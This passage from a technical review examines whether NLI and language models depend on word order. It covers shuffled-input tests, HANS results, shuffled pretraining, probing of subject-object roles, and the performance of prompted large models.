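Ordinary accuracy is 60%. Four of the five pairs have at least one correct shuffle, so Ω_max is 80%. Only pairs 1 and 2 pass the threshold of one third, so Ω_rand is 40%. P^c is the average of 100%, 80% and 30%, which is 70%. P^f is 20%, because pair 5 has no correct shuffle and is excluded from the average.

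### A figure that guessing would match

The table gives the results, in percent, for three models on the matched MNLI pairs. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The last two rows are calculations for hypothetical models, one that ignores word order but is as accurate as RoBERTa, and one that picks a label at random for every shuffle.

| Model | Normal order | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c | P^f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
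| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 96.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| InferSent | 65.8 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
| Order-blind model | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 100 | none |
| Random guesser | 33.3 | 100 | 48 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The abstract features the 98.7%, but we can conclude very little from it. A random guesser misses the correct label on all 100 shuffles with probability (2/3)^100, or about 2 in a billion billion, so its Ω_max is practically 100%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Ω_max approaches 1 as the number of shuffles grows. If anything, the 98.7% is evidence that RoBERTa responds to word order. A model that ignores word order gives every shuffle the label it gave the original, so its Ω_max can't exceed its accuracy on the original sentences.

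P^c is more informative. When RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffles, which is somewhat more than halfway from guessing to ignoring word order completely. InferSent's 84.2% is closer to ignoring word order completely, consistent with its failure on comparisons. P^f is only slightly above a third for all three models, so when a shuffle corrects a wrong answer, it may be mostly luck.

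On the MNLI and SNLI shuffles that they labelled correctly, the transformers also usually gave one label most of the probability, whereas they might have spread it evenly if the input had been meaningless to them. Their correct answers were therefore usually not near-ties between the three labels. This confidence doesn't show that they understood the scrambled text, since neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar input.

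The results are quite different on ANLI, a harder collection of pairs that people wrote to fool entailment models. RoBERTa labelled 45.6% of the first part of ANLI correctly in normal order, and Ω_max was 89.7%. There is little sign of anything but chance in this increase, because random guessing would have given an Ω_max of nearly 100% and an Ω_rand of 48%, compared with RoBERTa's Ω_rand of 36.4%. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless present the increase as a drastic improvement from reordering the words.

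RoBERTa's P^c was 72.6% on a Chinese entailment corpus, almost the same as on MNLI, so the tolerance of shuffling isn't peculiar to English. Shuffling the training sentences also lowered accuracy only slightly. RoBERTa scored 87.7% on normal MNLI pairs after fine-tuning on shuffled ones, 2.9 points less than after normal fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues had found a similar loss of 2.5 points for ESIM. RoBERTa had already learned about normal word order in pretraining, though, so its 87.7% doesn't measure how well a model would do if it had never seen normal English sentences.

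### Which shuffles the models accept

The models gave the correct label more often when a shuffle happened to keep words next to their original neighbours. But the transformers still gave the correct label to 66% of the shuffles that preserved the fewest neighbouring pairs, so leftover fragments of the original sentence explain only part of the result.

Sinha and colleagues then recorded which parts of speech usually appear near each word in the training data. The word "river", for instance, might often have an article or a preposition nearby. They then measured how well each shuffled sentence matched these patterns. The transformers accepted more shuffles when the match was good, while the older models did not. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the transformers may be partly reconstructing the original sentence from learned patterns in each word's usual neighbours. If so, a correct answer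 on a shuffled pair could result from syntactic knowledge.

### How people label shuffled pairs

Sinha and colleagues selected 200 shuffled MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. Two experts on entailment, one of them a linguist, then labelled the same pairs and got 58% and 38% right.

A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's average on all shuffles. RoBERTa labels half of the 200 pairs correctly in normal order and gets the other half wrong. Its average on random shuffles from these two groups is (70.7 + 38.3)/2, or about 55%, so one expert was slightly better than RoBERTa and the other much worse. This comparison is still inexact, because the shuffles that RoBERTa accepts may also be easier for people. Sinha and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Gupta and colleagues in which untrained crowdworkers gave the original label about 35% of the time, which is close to guessing.

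Both experts did better on the pairs that RoBERTa gets right in normal order (65% and 41%) than on the others (52% and 35%). Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the words alone give hints about the label. People seem able to use these hints too, although less reliably. The experts' difficulty with scrambled text supports the claim that RoBERTa handles it differently from people, but the size of the gap between them is very uncertain because there were only two experts and their scores differed by 20 points.

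### Training a model to be unsure about shuffled text

One remedy is to train the model to be undecided when the words are out of order. The entropy of a set of label probabilities P measures how evenly they are spread:

$$H(P)=-\sum_{\ell}P(\ell)\ln P(\ell)$$

It is zero if one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, if each of the three labels has a third. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with one shuffled copy (p̂, ĥ) of each training pair (p, h). The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the normal pair minus the entropy on the shuffled one:

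$$L=\sum_{(p,h,y)}\Big[-\ln P(y\mid p,h)-H\big(P(\cdot\mid\hat p,\hat h)\big)\Big]$$

Making L small pushes up the probability of the correct label y on the normal pair and evens out the probabilities on the shuffled pair. (The formula printed in the paper has both signs reversed. Minimising it would teach the model to avoid correct labels and to be certain about scrambled text.)

Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs hardly changed (90.5% to 90.8%), while Ω_max fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Ω_max ended between 32.8% and 33.4% on all seven test sets, which differ greatly in difficulty.

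A model would get this score by giving all shuffled text the same label. Suppose every label gets almost exactly a third of the probability, but "neutral" always gets slightly more than the others. The model then answers "neutral" to all 100 shuffles of every pair, so Ω_max counts all the neutral pairs, about a third of the test set, and no others. If the differences between labels varied at random from one shuffle to the next, the model would be just as undecided, but Ω_max would be back near 100%.

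A model that has to choose one of three labels can get an Ω_max far below a third only by avoiding the correct label, which requires knowing that label. The remedy had therefore already done about as well as this measure allows, although Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement and note that no model came close to zero.

### An extra label for invalid input

*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* proposes an extra label that avoids this problem. Forced Invalidation adds one shuffled pair labelled "invalid" for every normal training pair. The shuffling reorders single words in some pairs and chunks of two or three words in others, in equal numbers.

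After this training, BERT flagged 99% of MNLI pairs as invalid when the words of either sentence were in random order, and about 95% when the shuffling kept chunks of three words together. It wrongly flagged only 1.4% of normal matched pairs. It also flagged at least 93% of shuffled ANLI pairs, although it had trained only on MNLI.

A model can detect scrambled text from sequences such as "the of were" without working out who did what to whom, so the effect on HANS is more interesting. Accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence pairs rose from 0.6% to 38.1%, and the model still accepted 99.6% of the entailed ones. None of the 100 ordinary BERT runs had exceeded 14% on these non-entailed pairs, so the gain is unlikely to come from a favorable random seed. On the non-entailed constituent pairs, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 11.5%, which is within the range of the ordinary runs.

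The model also improved on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs but became less accurate on entailed ones, so part of the gain may be another shift towards rejecting hypotheses. Min and colleagues had found no clear benefit from small sets of shuffled pairs with random labels. Forced Invalidation used hundreds of thousands of shuffled pairs and gave them a fitting label, and either difference could explain its better results.

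### Recovering the order from the words

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models they tested don't "know syntax" as people do. This would follow if people needed the original word order to understand a sentence, but the words alone are often enough. Someone who sees "bone", "the", "a", "dog" and "chewed" will probably work out, partly from English grammar, that the dog chewed the bone.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, measured how often a computer can recover the order in this way. GPT-2 assigns a probability to each word given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole sentence, so one can look for the most probable order π of the words:

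$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(w_{\pi(i)}\mid w_{\pi(1)},\dots,w_{\pi(i-1)}\big)$$

A sentence of 15 words has more than a trillion orders, too many to try, so the program starts from a random order and improves it step by step. It cuts the sentence in three to five places and rearranges the pieces, a technique from research on finding the shortest route through a set of cities. To find promising cuts, it uses GPT-2's estimates of how likely each word is to follow each of the others. GPT-2 then scores 128 of the best candidates in full, and the program keeps the most probable one if it beats the current order. The search ends after 128 rounds without progress.

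Whitammer and colleagues had three people compare 250 Wikipedia sentences with a program's reconstructions of them. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, more than half of the reconstructions had a similar or identical meaning. Longer sentences were much harder to reconstruct. In one failure, the original sentence said that Mao's essay furthers the thesis of Marx and Lenin, but the program's version said that their essay furthers his thesis.

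BERT could also answer most entailment questions from the reconstructed sentences. Fine-tuned on MNLI in the usual way, it scored 83.7% on normal pairs and 65.5% on randomly shuffled ones. When the program first put the words of each shuffled sentence into their most probable order, BERT scored 79.4%, recovering about three quarters of the loss from shuffling. On RTE, a much smaller entailment collection, it scored 64.8% with both the original and the reconstructed order.

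The program and BERT together receive only the words of each sentence, not their order, so apart from chance in the search, they form an order-blind model. Yet by using grammar, they beat Decomposable Attention by seven points on MNLI. An order-blind model can therefore have learned a lot of syntax, and a high score on shuffled pairs doesn't show that a model has failed to learn it.

However, the argument doesn't excuse the failures on HANS. "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" contain the same words, so the search would have to produce the same sentence for both. BERT would then compare that sentence with itself and answer "entailment". The search can recover the original order only when one arrangement is clearly more likely than the others, and in HANS both are plausible.

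It is also unclear how much of this reconstruction happens inside an entailment model. The search raised BERT's score by 14 points, so BERT cannot put scrambled words in order as well as the search does. GPT-2 doesn't reorder them automatically either. When Whitammer and colleagues randomised the last seven words or word pieces before the one it had to predict, its accuracy fell from 38% to 14%. It could identify the true order of those seven in 83% of cases, but only by scoring all 5,040 possible orders, given the text before them, and picking the most probable.

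### When encoders do depend on order

Other experiments show that encoders respond strongly to word order in some cases. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) studied how BERT represents subjects and objects. In its early layers, the representation depends mostly on the word itself. This usually gives the right role, since a noun like "child" is more likely to be a subject than one like "ball". In the later layers, word order becomes crucial for nouns in unusual roles, as when a ball throws a child. BERT thus seems to use order mainly where the words alone would mislead it. Many shuffled MNLI pairs can be classified without word order.

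Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested two multilingual encoders without fine-tuning. They hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each sentence and had the model predict it. Shuffling all the words cut accuracy to nearly zero in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. Swapping grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, caused smaller but still large drops. Predicting the exact missing word is much harder than choosing one of three labels, so these drops aren't comparable with the 20 or so points that models lose on MNLI. But they do show that pretrained encoders are quite sensitive to word order. Much of the tolerance for shuffling in entailment models must therefore come from the task, which they can often solve from the words alone.

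### Local and global order

Shuffling moves words far from their original positions but leaves the words intact. In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) asked whether displacing words or disrupting the words themselves does more harm. They altered text in 50 ways, by moving words, pieces of words or single characters, and tested models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI.

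They measured global disturbance by how far the characters move. If character j of a text with k characters moves from position p(j) to p′(j), the measure is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|p'(j)-p(j)\big|$$

A value of 0.3 means characters moved by 30% of the text's length on average. The measure of local order is how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive, with 1 meaning all of them.

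| Text | Global disturbance | Local order preserved |
|---|---|---|
| The scholar is typesetting. | 0 | 1 |
| scholar typesetting is The. | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.04 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the words have moved far but are easy to recognise. In the third, every character is close to its original place, but the words are hard to read. The models' scores correlated strongly with local order and only weakly with global disturbance. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks (which process text through small sliding windows), with and without pretraining.

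Breaking up the characters of a word also changes the pieces that a model receives as input, so the model may fail to recognise the word. Clouâtre and colleagues checked this explanation by including models that read single characters, and found the same pattern. Still, most of the damage to local order came from changes within words. Shuffling whole words had only a limited effect on the measure, which helps to explain why models tolerate it. Swapping subject and object would hardly change the measure, since nearly every pair of neighbouring characters in "The judge paid the actor" also occurs in "The actor paid the judge". So although the measure predicts how well a model can read damaged text, it doesn't show whether the model has understood who paid.

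Local word order also matters. When Sinha and colleagues kept some of a sentence's words together as a block and shuffled the rest, the models accepted more of the shuffled sentences if more of the original sequence was intact.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

All these models had seen normal sentences in pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, so that the model could learn which words occur together but supposedly not their order. In other versions, they shuffled chunks of up to four words, drew words at random according to their frequency, or kept the normal text but removed the position vectors. They then fine-tuned each model on normal sentences.

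The table shows percent accuracy on matched MNLI pairs and on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, a paraphrase test whose pairs use the same words in different orders.

| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Chunks of four words shuffled | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Single words shuffled | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 63.4 | 57.2 |
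| None | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by only 3.5 points on MNLI and 4.8 on PAWS. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mostly because the model learns which words occur together, and that it can learn what it needs to know about word order during fine-tuning.

To test the second part of this claim, they also shuffled the fine-tuning data and evaluated the models on normal pairs. The model with normal pretraining still reached 83.0% on MNLI but dropped to 72.0% on PAWS, with large differences between runs. The model with shuffled pretraining dropped from 89.7% to 73.3% on PAWS. PAWS therefore requires a model to learn something about word order in fine-tuning, while MNLI requires much less. Even the high PAWS scores don't prove that a model learned grammar, because Yu and Ettinger had earlier found that the distance between the swapped words partly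 predicts the answer.

The loss was larger on grammar tests that involve no fine-tuning. In one, the model had to prefer the correct verb form when another noun stood between the verb and its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The model scored 91% after normal pretraining and 59% after shuffled pretraining, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set of sentences, the scores were 88% and 71%.

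When Sinha and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict grammatical trees from the models' internal vectors, the difference was smaller, with 80% versus 69% of links correct on one dataset. But the model pretrained on words sampled by frequency got 74% on the same test, although its pretraining text contained no sentences. Much of that score must come from what the small network learned, so these scores are weak evidence that any of the models had learned syntax.

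Sinha and colleagues also considered whether the model could have worked out the original word order during pretraining. They had used the same random seed for every sentence, which might have shuffled all sentences of equal length in the same way, and a network could learn to undo that. Varying the seed barely changed accuracy on MNLI (82.9% instead of 82.6%) and slightly raised the PAWS score. They also argue more generally that a model reconstructing a sentence from its words can find only the most likely order, whereas syntax concerns the actual order, which determines the correct label for sentences like those in HANS.

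### How order leaked into the shuffled text

Of the models pretrained on shuffled text, the one with position vectors scored 19 points higher on MNLI than the one without. Position vectors should have been useless in pretraining if the shuffled text contained no information about order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found three ways in which order had survived the shuffling.

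Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split the rarer ones into pieces. A word such as "downcurved" might become "down", "cur" and "ved", which always stayed together in the right order. The model could therefore learn that neighbouring positions belong together, even though the word order was random. Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled either before or after splitting, and the position vectors retained more information about order when the shuffling came first.

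Some neighbouring words also stay together by chance. In a sentence of n words, there are (n − 1)! orders in which a given pair remains adjacent and in sequence, out of n! in total, so under simple random shuffling the probability is

$$\frac{(n-1)!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n}$$

This is 20% for a sentence of five words but only 4% for one of 25, so short sentences leak the most.

The third leak is sentence length. Some words are typical of short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", and only long sentences have late positions. A word's position therefore carries a little information even after complete shuffling. To confirm this, Ravishankar and colleagues generated sentences from random words. The position vectors showed a pattern only when short and long sentences used different mixes of words.

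A model apparently has to learn to use positions during pretraining. When Ravishankar and colleagues took the model pretrained without position vectors and added them just before fine-tuning, its scores improved only on MNLI, and only slightly. Adding random noise had a similar effect on MNLI, so that gain probably had nothing to do with word order. The model pretrained on shuffled text had therefore learned something that it could not have learned from the fine-tuning data, which weakens the claim that word order in pretraining hardly matters.

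Ravishankar and colleagues also tried to read word order directly from the models' internal vectors. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, given the words' vectors. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normally pretrained model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position vectors. They take this as evidence that the shuffled model contains information about natural word order. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models received the sentences in normal order. The classifier can succeed if a network just passes each word's position through to its last layer, which requires no information about which orders are normal in English.

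### Tasks on which shuffled pretraining costs more

The small loss on MNLI and PAWS may be due more to these tests than to pretraining. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same models on harder tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
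| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| CommitmentBank (whether a clause under a word like "if" or "not" is presented as true) | 87.4 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news summary) | 72.8 | 60.4 | 23.5 |

WinoGrande contains problems like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which isn't clear from the words without their order. Guessing gives 50%, so shuffled pretraining removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues, which probably contributed to the larger drops in performance. All fine-tuning used normal sentences, so it evidently can't always make up for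 what a model missed in pretraining.

### A search for grammatical trees in 2026

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (August 2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues re-examined the model pretrained on shuffled words. They looked for a mapping of its word vectors into a space where the distance between two words reflects the number of grammatical links between them. They then connected the nearest words to form a tree and compared it with the correct one. BERT's best layer yielded 81.5% of the correct links, and the shuffled model's best layer yielded 9.3%.

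A random tree would do about as well, because any particular link appears in 2/n of all possible trees connecting n words. That is about 9% for a sentence of 23 words, the average in a standard test section of the newspaper corpus that Vigneaux and colleagues used. Set phrases such as "up to" were among the easiest for BERT but among the hardest for the shuffled model. Links between distant words were harder to recover than links between close ones in BERT, but distance made almost no difference in the shuffled model.

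This result appears to contradict the idea that much syntax survives shuffled pretraining, but 9% is surprisingly low given the earlier measurements. Many grammatical links join neighbouring words, so a method that recovers only word positions should score far higher, and Ravishankar and colleagues could predict these positions fairly well from the same model's vectors. Sinha and colleagues' simplest tree-reading network had also found 57% of the links in the same newspaper corpus. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, but so may a technical mismatch between the model and the new test. Vigneaux and colleagues compared the shuffled model with BERT and four other networks. Running the test on the normally pretrained RoBERTa from the original experiment would help to separate the effect of shuffling from that of any mismatch.

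## Word order in prompted large language models

A prompted language model gets the entailment task in its input, called the prompt, without further training on the task. The prompt might contain the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, then the word "Answer". A program compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word and picks the more probable word. The prompt can also contain a few solved pairs, which researchers call examples or shots. Since prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, the model can't learn the overlap heuristic from hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs, as BERT did. But it may have learned the heuristic in pretraining, or may infer it from the examples.

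### The first results on HANS

In 2022, Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one example and 73.2% with several. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did much better than guessing.

Much of the early failure occurred because the large model, when given no examples, strongly preferred one label regardless of the sentence pair. The labels of the examples shifted this preference. With two examples, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73% if both were entailments. With more examples and an adjusted threshold between the two answers, it reached 78.6%.

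With 32 examples and a correction for the default answer, the model rejected 97.5% of the subject-object swaps and 94.7% of the passives whose hypothesis reverses the roles, and it accepted 74.6% of the entailed passives. Its rejection rates for the two kinds of passive therefore differed by 69 points, compared with one point for the 100 BERT runs. Rejecting every hypothesis that reverses the order of the nouns can't produce this result, since that rule gets both kinds of passive wrong. However, the examples came from HANS's own templates, though never from the same category as the test pair.

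The model also rejected too many valid hypotheses. It correctly labeled only 64% of the entailed lexical overlap pairs, and fewer than half of those like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", which entails "The secretaries saw the actors".

### Eight examples from MNLI

Examples from HANS in a prompt may teach a model how to answer HANS. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* by taking their eight examples from MNLI. They tested ten models on 100 HANS pairs for each heuristic and label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered straight away.

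| Model | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, non-entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Subsequence, non-entailed | Constituent, entailed | Constituent, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 59 | 86 | 55 | 76 | 59 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 81 | 99 | 99 | 70 | 96 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 84 | 98 | 67 | 86 | 64 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 96 | 99 | 100 | 50 | 96 | 61 |
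| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 82 | 69 | 27 | 96 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 48 | 98 | 49 |
| PaLM | 94 | 97 | 99 | 57 | 100 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM | 99 | 78 | 100 | 36 | 100 | 3 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 84 | 99 | 98 | 78 | 99 | 27 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 80 | 96 | 95 | 56 | 91 | 55 |

The models did far better than BERT on the lexical overlap pairs. Eight of the ten rejected non-entailed pairs more often than entailed pairs by over 75 percentage points, while the average gap for the BERT runs was 24 points. GPT-4 got 94% of both kinds right.

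Most of the errors were on the other two groups. The paper's main table averages all three, which gives GPT-4 only 64% on non-entailed pairs and makes it look more dependent on overlap than it was. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic fails on all three groups, but GPT-4 behaved as if it often accepted a hypothesis that forms an unbroken stretch of the premise. A model has to use word order to accept such stretches and still reject rearrangements of the same words.

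The samples were small, with only about 20 pairs per construction, and the scores don't separate passives from swaps.

Mueller and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model had to describe the grammar of the two sentences, following descriptions the researchers had written for the eight examples. This mostly made the models accept more hypotheses. GPT-3 went from rejecting 86% of the non-entailed overlap pairs to rejecting none. GPT-4 hardly changed on these pairs (94% to 92%) but fell from 49% to 35% on the non-entailed constituent pairs. There were exceptions, such as Flan-PaLM, which improved from 78% to 96% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo got at most 16% right in every group, entailed or not, probably because it often gave no usable answer.

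One description in the paper compares "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with "The lawyer advised the actor". It wrongly names the actor as the subject of the second sentence, omits who gave the advice, and ends with the answer yes. Short descriptions in a fixed format are quite different from the long reasoning that newer models learn to produce in training, so the harm may not carry over to those models.

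Another experiment in the same paper tested whether models follow grammar or position when they turn statements into questions. The eight examples fitted two rules equally well: moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, or moving the first one. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", only the first rule gives a correct question, which begins with "Haven't". But the models' errors typically came from a third rule, moving whichever auxiliary had no negation, although half of the verbs in the examples were negative. In a second task, changing verbs to the present tense, most errors came from relying on position, with the models making a verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject. All the models still got agreement right more often than not.

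### Model size, contamination and newer tests

Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which have had pretraining but no training to follow instructions. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were Mistral models. On HANS, as on most of their entailment tests, the models did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with one, and gained little after three or four. Larger models did better, even though the three Llama models had trained on the same amount of text. Mueller and colleagues had found that size predicted performance poorly, but they compared models from different families with different training. Madaan and colleagues' HANS scores combine both labels, so they don't show which errors went away.

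A model could also do well because it saw the HANS pairs in pretraining. To check for this, Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models and searched their training text for runs of eight word pieces that also occur in HANS. They found almost none. This doesn't rule out such exposure in the released models, and the search would miss new sentences made from the same templates.

A more recent score is the 82% that GPT-4o reached without graphs in the experiment with meaning graphs.

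*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests GPT-4o and two newer models on ordinary entailment pairs after deleting all the nouns or all the verbs. It reports how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

$$R=\frac{\text{accuracy after deletion}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on the full text}-\text{chance}}$$

The table gives R for MNLI, along with accuracy on the full text.

| Model | Full text | R without nouns | R without verbs |
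|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

On MNLI, GPT-4o kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when the nouns were removed, even though no reader could then tell who did what to whom. MNLI accuracy is therefore still weak evidence that a model tracks these roles, even for newer models. RoBERTa kept the largest share of its advantage, perhaps because it had learned MNLI's cues during fine-tuning. On RTE, RoBERTa kept only 19% of its advantage without nouns, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

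Prompted models can also fall back on a default answer when the input is altered. GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 38% of MNLI pairs when the nouns were present and 65% when they were deleted. The paper corrects for such shifts. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would seem to have kept 22% of its advantage instead of 49%.

Deleting words is a different test from rearranging them, so these results don't show how well the newer models handle swaps and passives. The HANS scores of older models also don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. GPT-4 already got most of the overlap pairs right in 2023, so BERT's failures may not persist in newer models.

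### Similar vectors for opposite meanings

A correct answer on a swap suggests that a model used word order for that question, but it doesn't show how much the roles affect the model's overall representation of the sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this effect from the models' internal vectors. They didn't ask the models questions because a wrong answer might only mean that a model had misunderstood the question.

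They used BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion, all with pretraining only. They wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and made four variants of each:

| Variant | Who saved whom | Form | Nouns and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active | Synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive | Same |
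| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Active | Same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Passive | Synonyms |

For each sentence they took one vector, from BERT's opening marker or from the full stop in the other models. They compared the vectors u and v of two sentences by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

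A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the swapped sentence, which describes the opposite event, than to the passive, which describes the same one. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they rated the passive as more similar to the original.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the vectors more than roles do. Shared words may explain part of the result, because the swap has the same words as the original while the passive adds "was" and "by". All four models also placed the swap closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which has the same form and meaning but different words.

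The roles might still affect a small part of the vector, which a comparison of whole vectors would miss. To look for such an effect, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using twelve constructions such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each construction also had a version with giver and recipient exchanged. The twelve constructions were meant to prevent a classifier from identifying the roles with a simple rule. With only actives and passives, it could have compared the order of the nouns and checked for "by".

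The researchers trained a simple classifier to decide from the vectors of two sentences whether the giver and recipient were the same in both. They trained it on ten of the constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, reached about 63%, but its results ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the two test constructions. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the vectors may contain the roles in a more complicated form.

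The results for attention heads were quite different. Denning and colleagues gave the classifier the weights that each of BERT's 144 heads assigned between the verb and the nouns. With the best head's weights, it classified 79% of the pairs correctly. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the giver than to the recipient in most constructions, wherever they appeared in the sentence. The researchers tested only BERT's heads because the method required weights in both directions, and the other three models can't attend to later words.

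A test like HANS can't distinguish a model that lacks information about roles from one that has it but doesn't use it. BERT seems to have some of this information before fine-tuning, which fits Min and colleagues' missed connection hypothesis. But the classifier's success doesn't prove that BERT itself uses this head to identify roles.

A model may still distinguish two sentences with similar vectors, since a small difference between vectors may be enough to change an answer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave swapped sentences vectors closer to the original's than it gave passives, but in Mueller and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter version rejected 99% of the non-entailed overlap pairs. Overall similarity matters more in search, where a swapped sentence may rank above a true paraphrase.

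### Strengthening a few attention heads

Researchers can test whether a model uses an attention head by changing the head's activity and observing the output. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* does this for sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", in which "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her".

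Activation patching runs a model on two sentence beginnings, copies one component's activity from one run into the other, and measures how much the prediction of the next word changes. In Pythia, a language model with a billion parameters, a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect in all seven constructions of this type. Amplifying three of these heads also improved the model's preference for grammatical sentences in several other constructions.

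The paper then multiplies the activity of such heads in Gemma 3 1B by a constant factor and tests the model on HANS.

| Factor | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (weakened) | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

The model's accuracy is 2.6 points higher than the unchanged model's, a gain of about 780 of the 30,000 pairs. Because half of the HANS pairs are entailed, a model with accuracy A has a rejection rate 2A − 1 higher on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones. This difference rose from 4.6 to 9.8 points, and a perfect model's would be 100.

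The steady rise over four settings suggests that the effect is real, but the researchers ran each setting only once. Part of the gain could come from the model favoring its default answer less, as in Megatron-Turing NLG. Separate results for each construction would test the explanation better, but the paper gives only the total. The heads process sentences in which an object comes before its verb, so amplifying them should help with relative clauses such as "the banker who the tourists saw". There is less reason to expect a gain on simple subject-object swaps, where every object follows its verb.

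### Using word order and restoring it

A model can use word order and still be unable to restore it in scrambled text. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested restoration with OrderProbe, a collection of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one acceptable order, whereas a scrambled sentence often has several. For example, the Chinese expression "qing guo qing cheng", literally "topple state, topple city", describes a woman of extreme beauty. The researchers gave each of twelve models all 23 wrong orders of every expression and asked for the original and its meaning.

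Without examples or written reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. Written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%, but other models gained much less, and Qwen-3-8B got slightly worse. The models often explained an expression correctly but wrote its characters in the wrong order.

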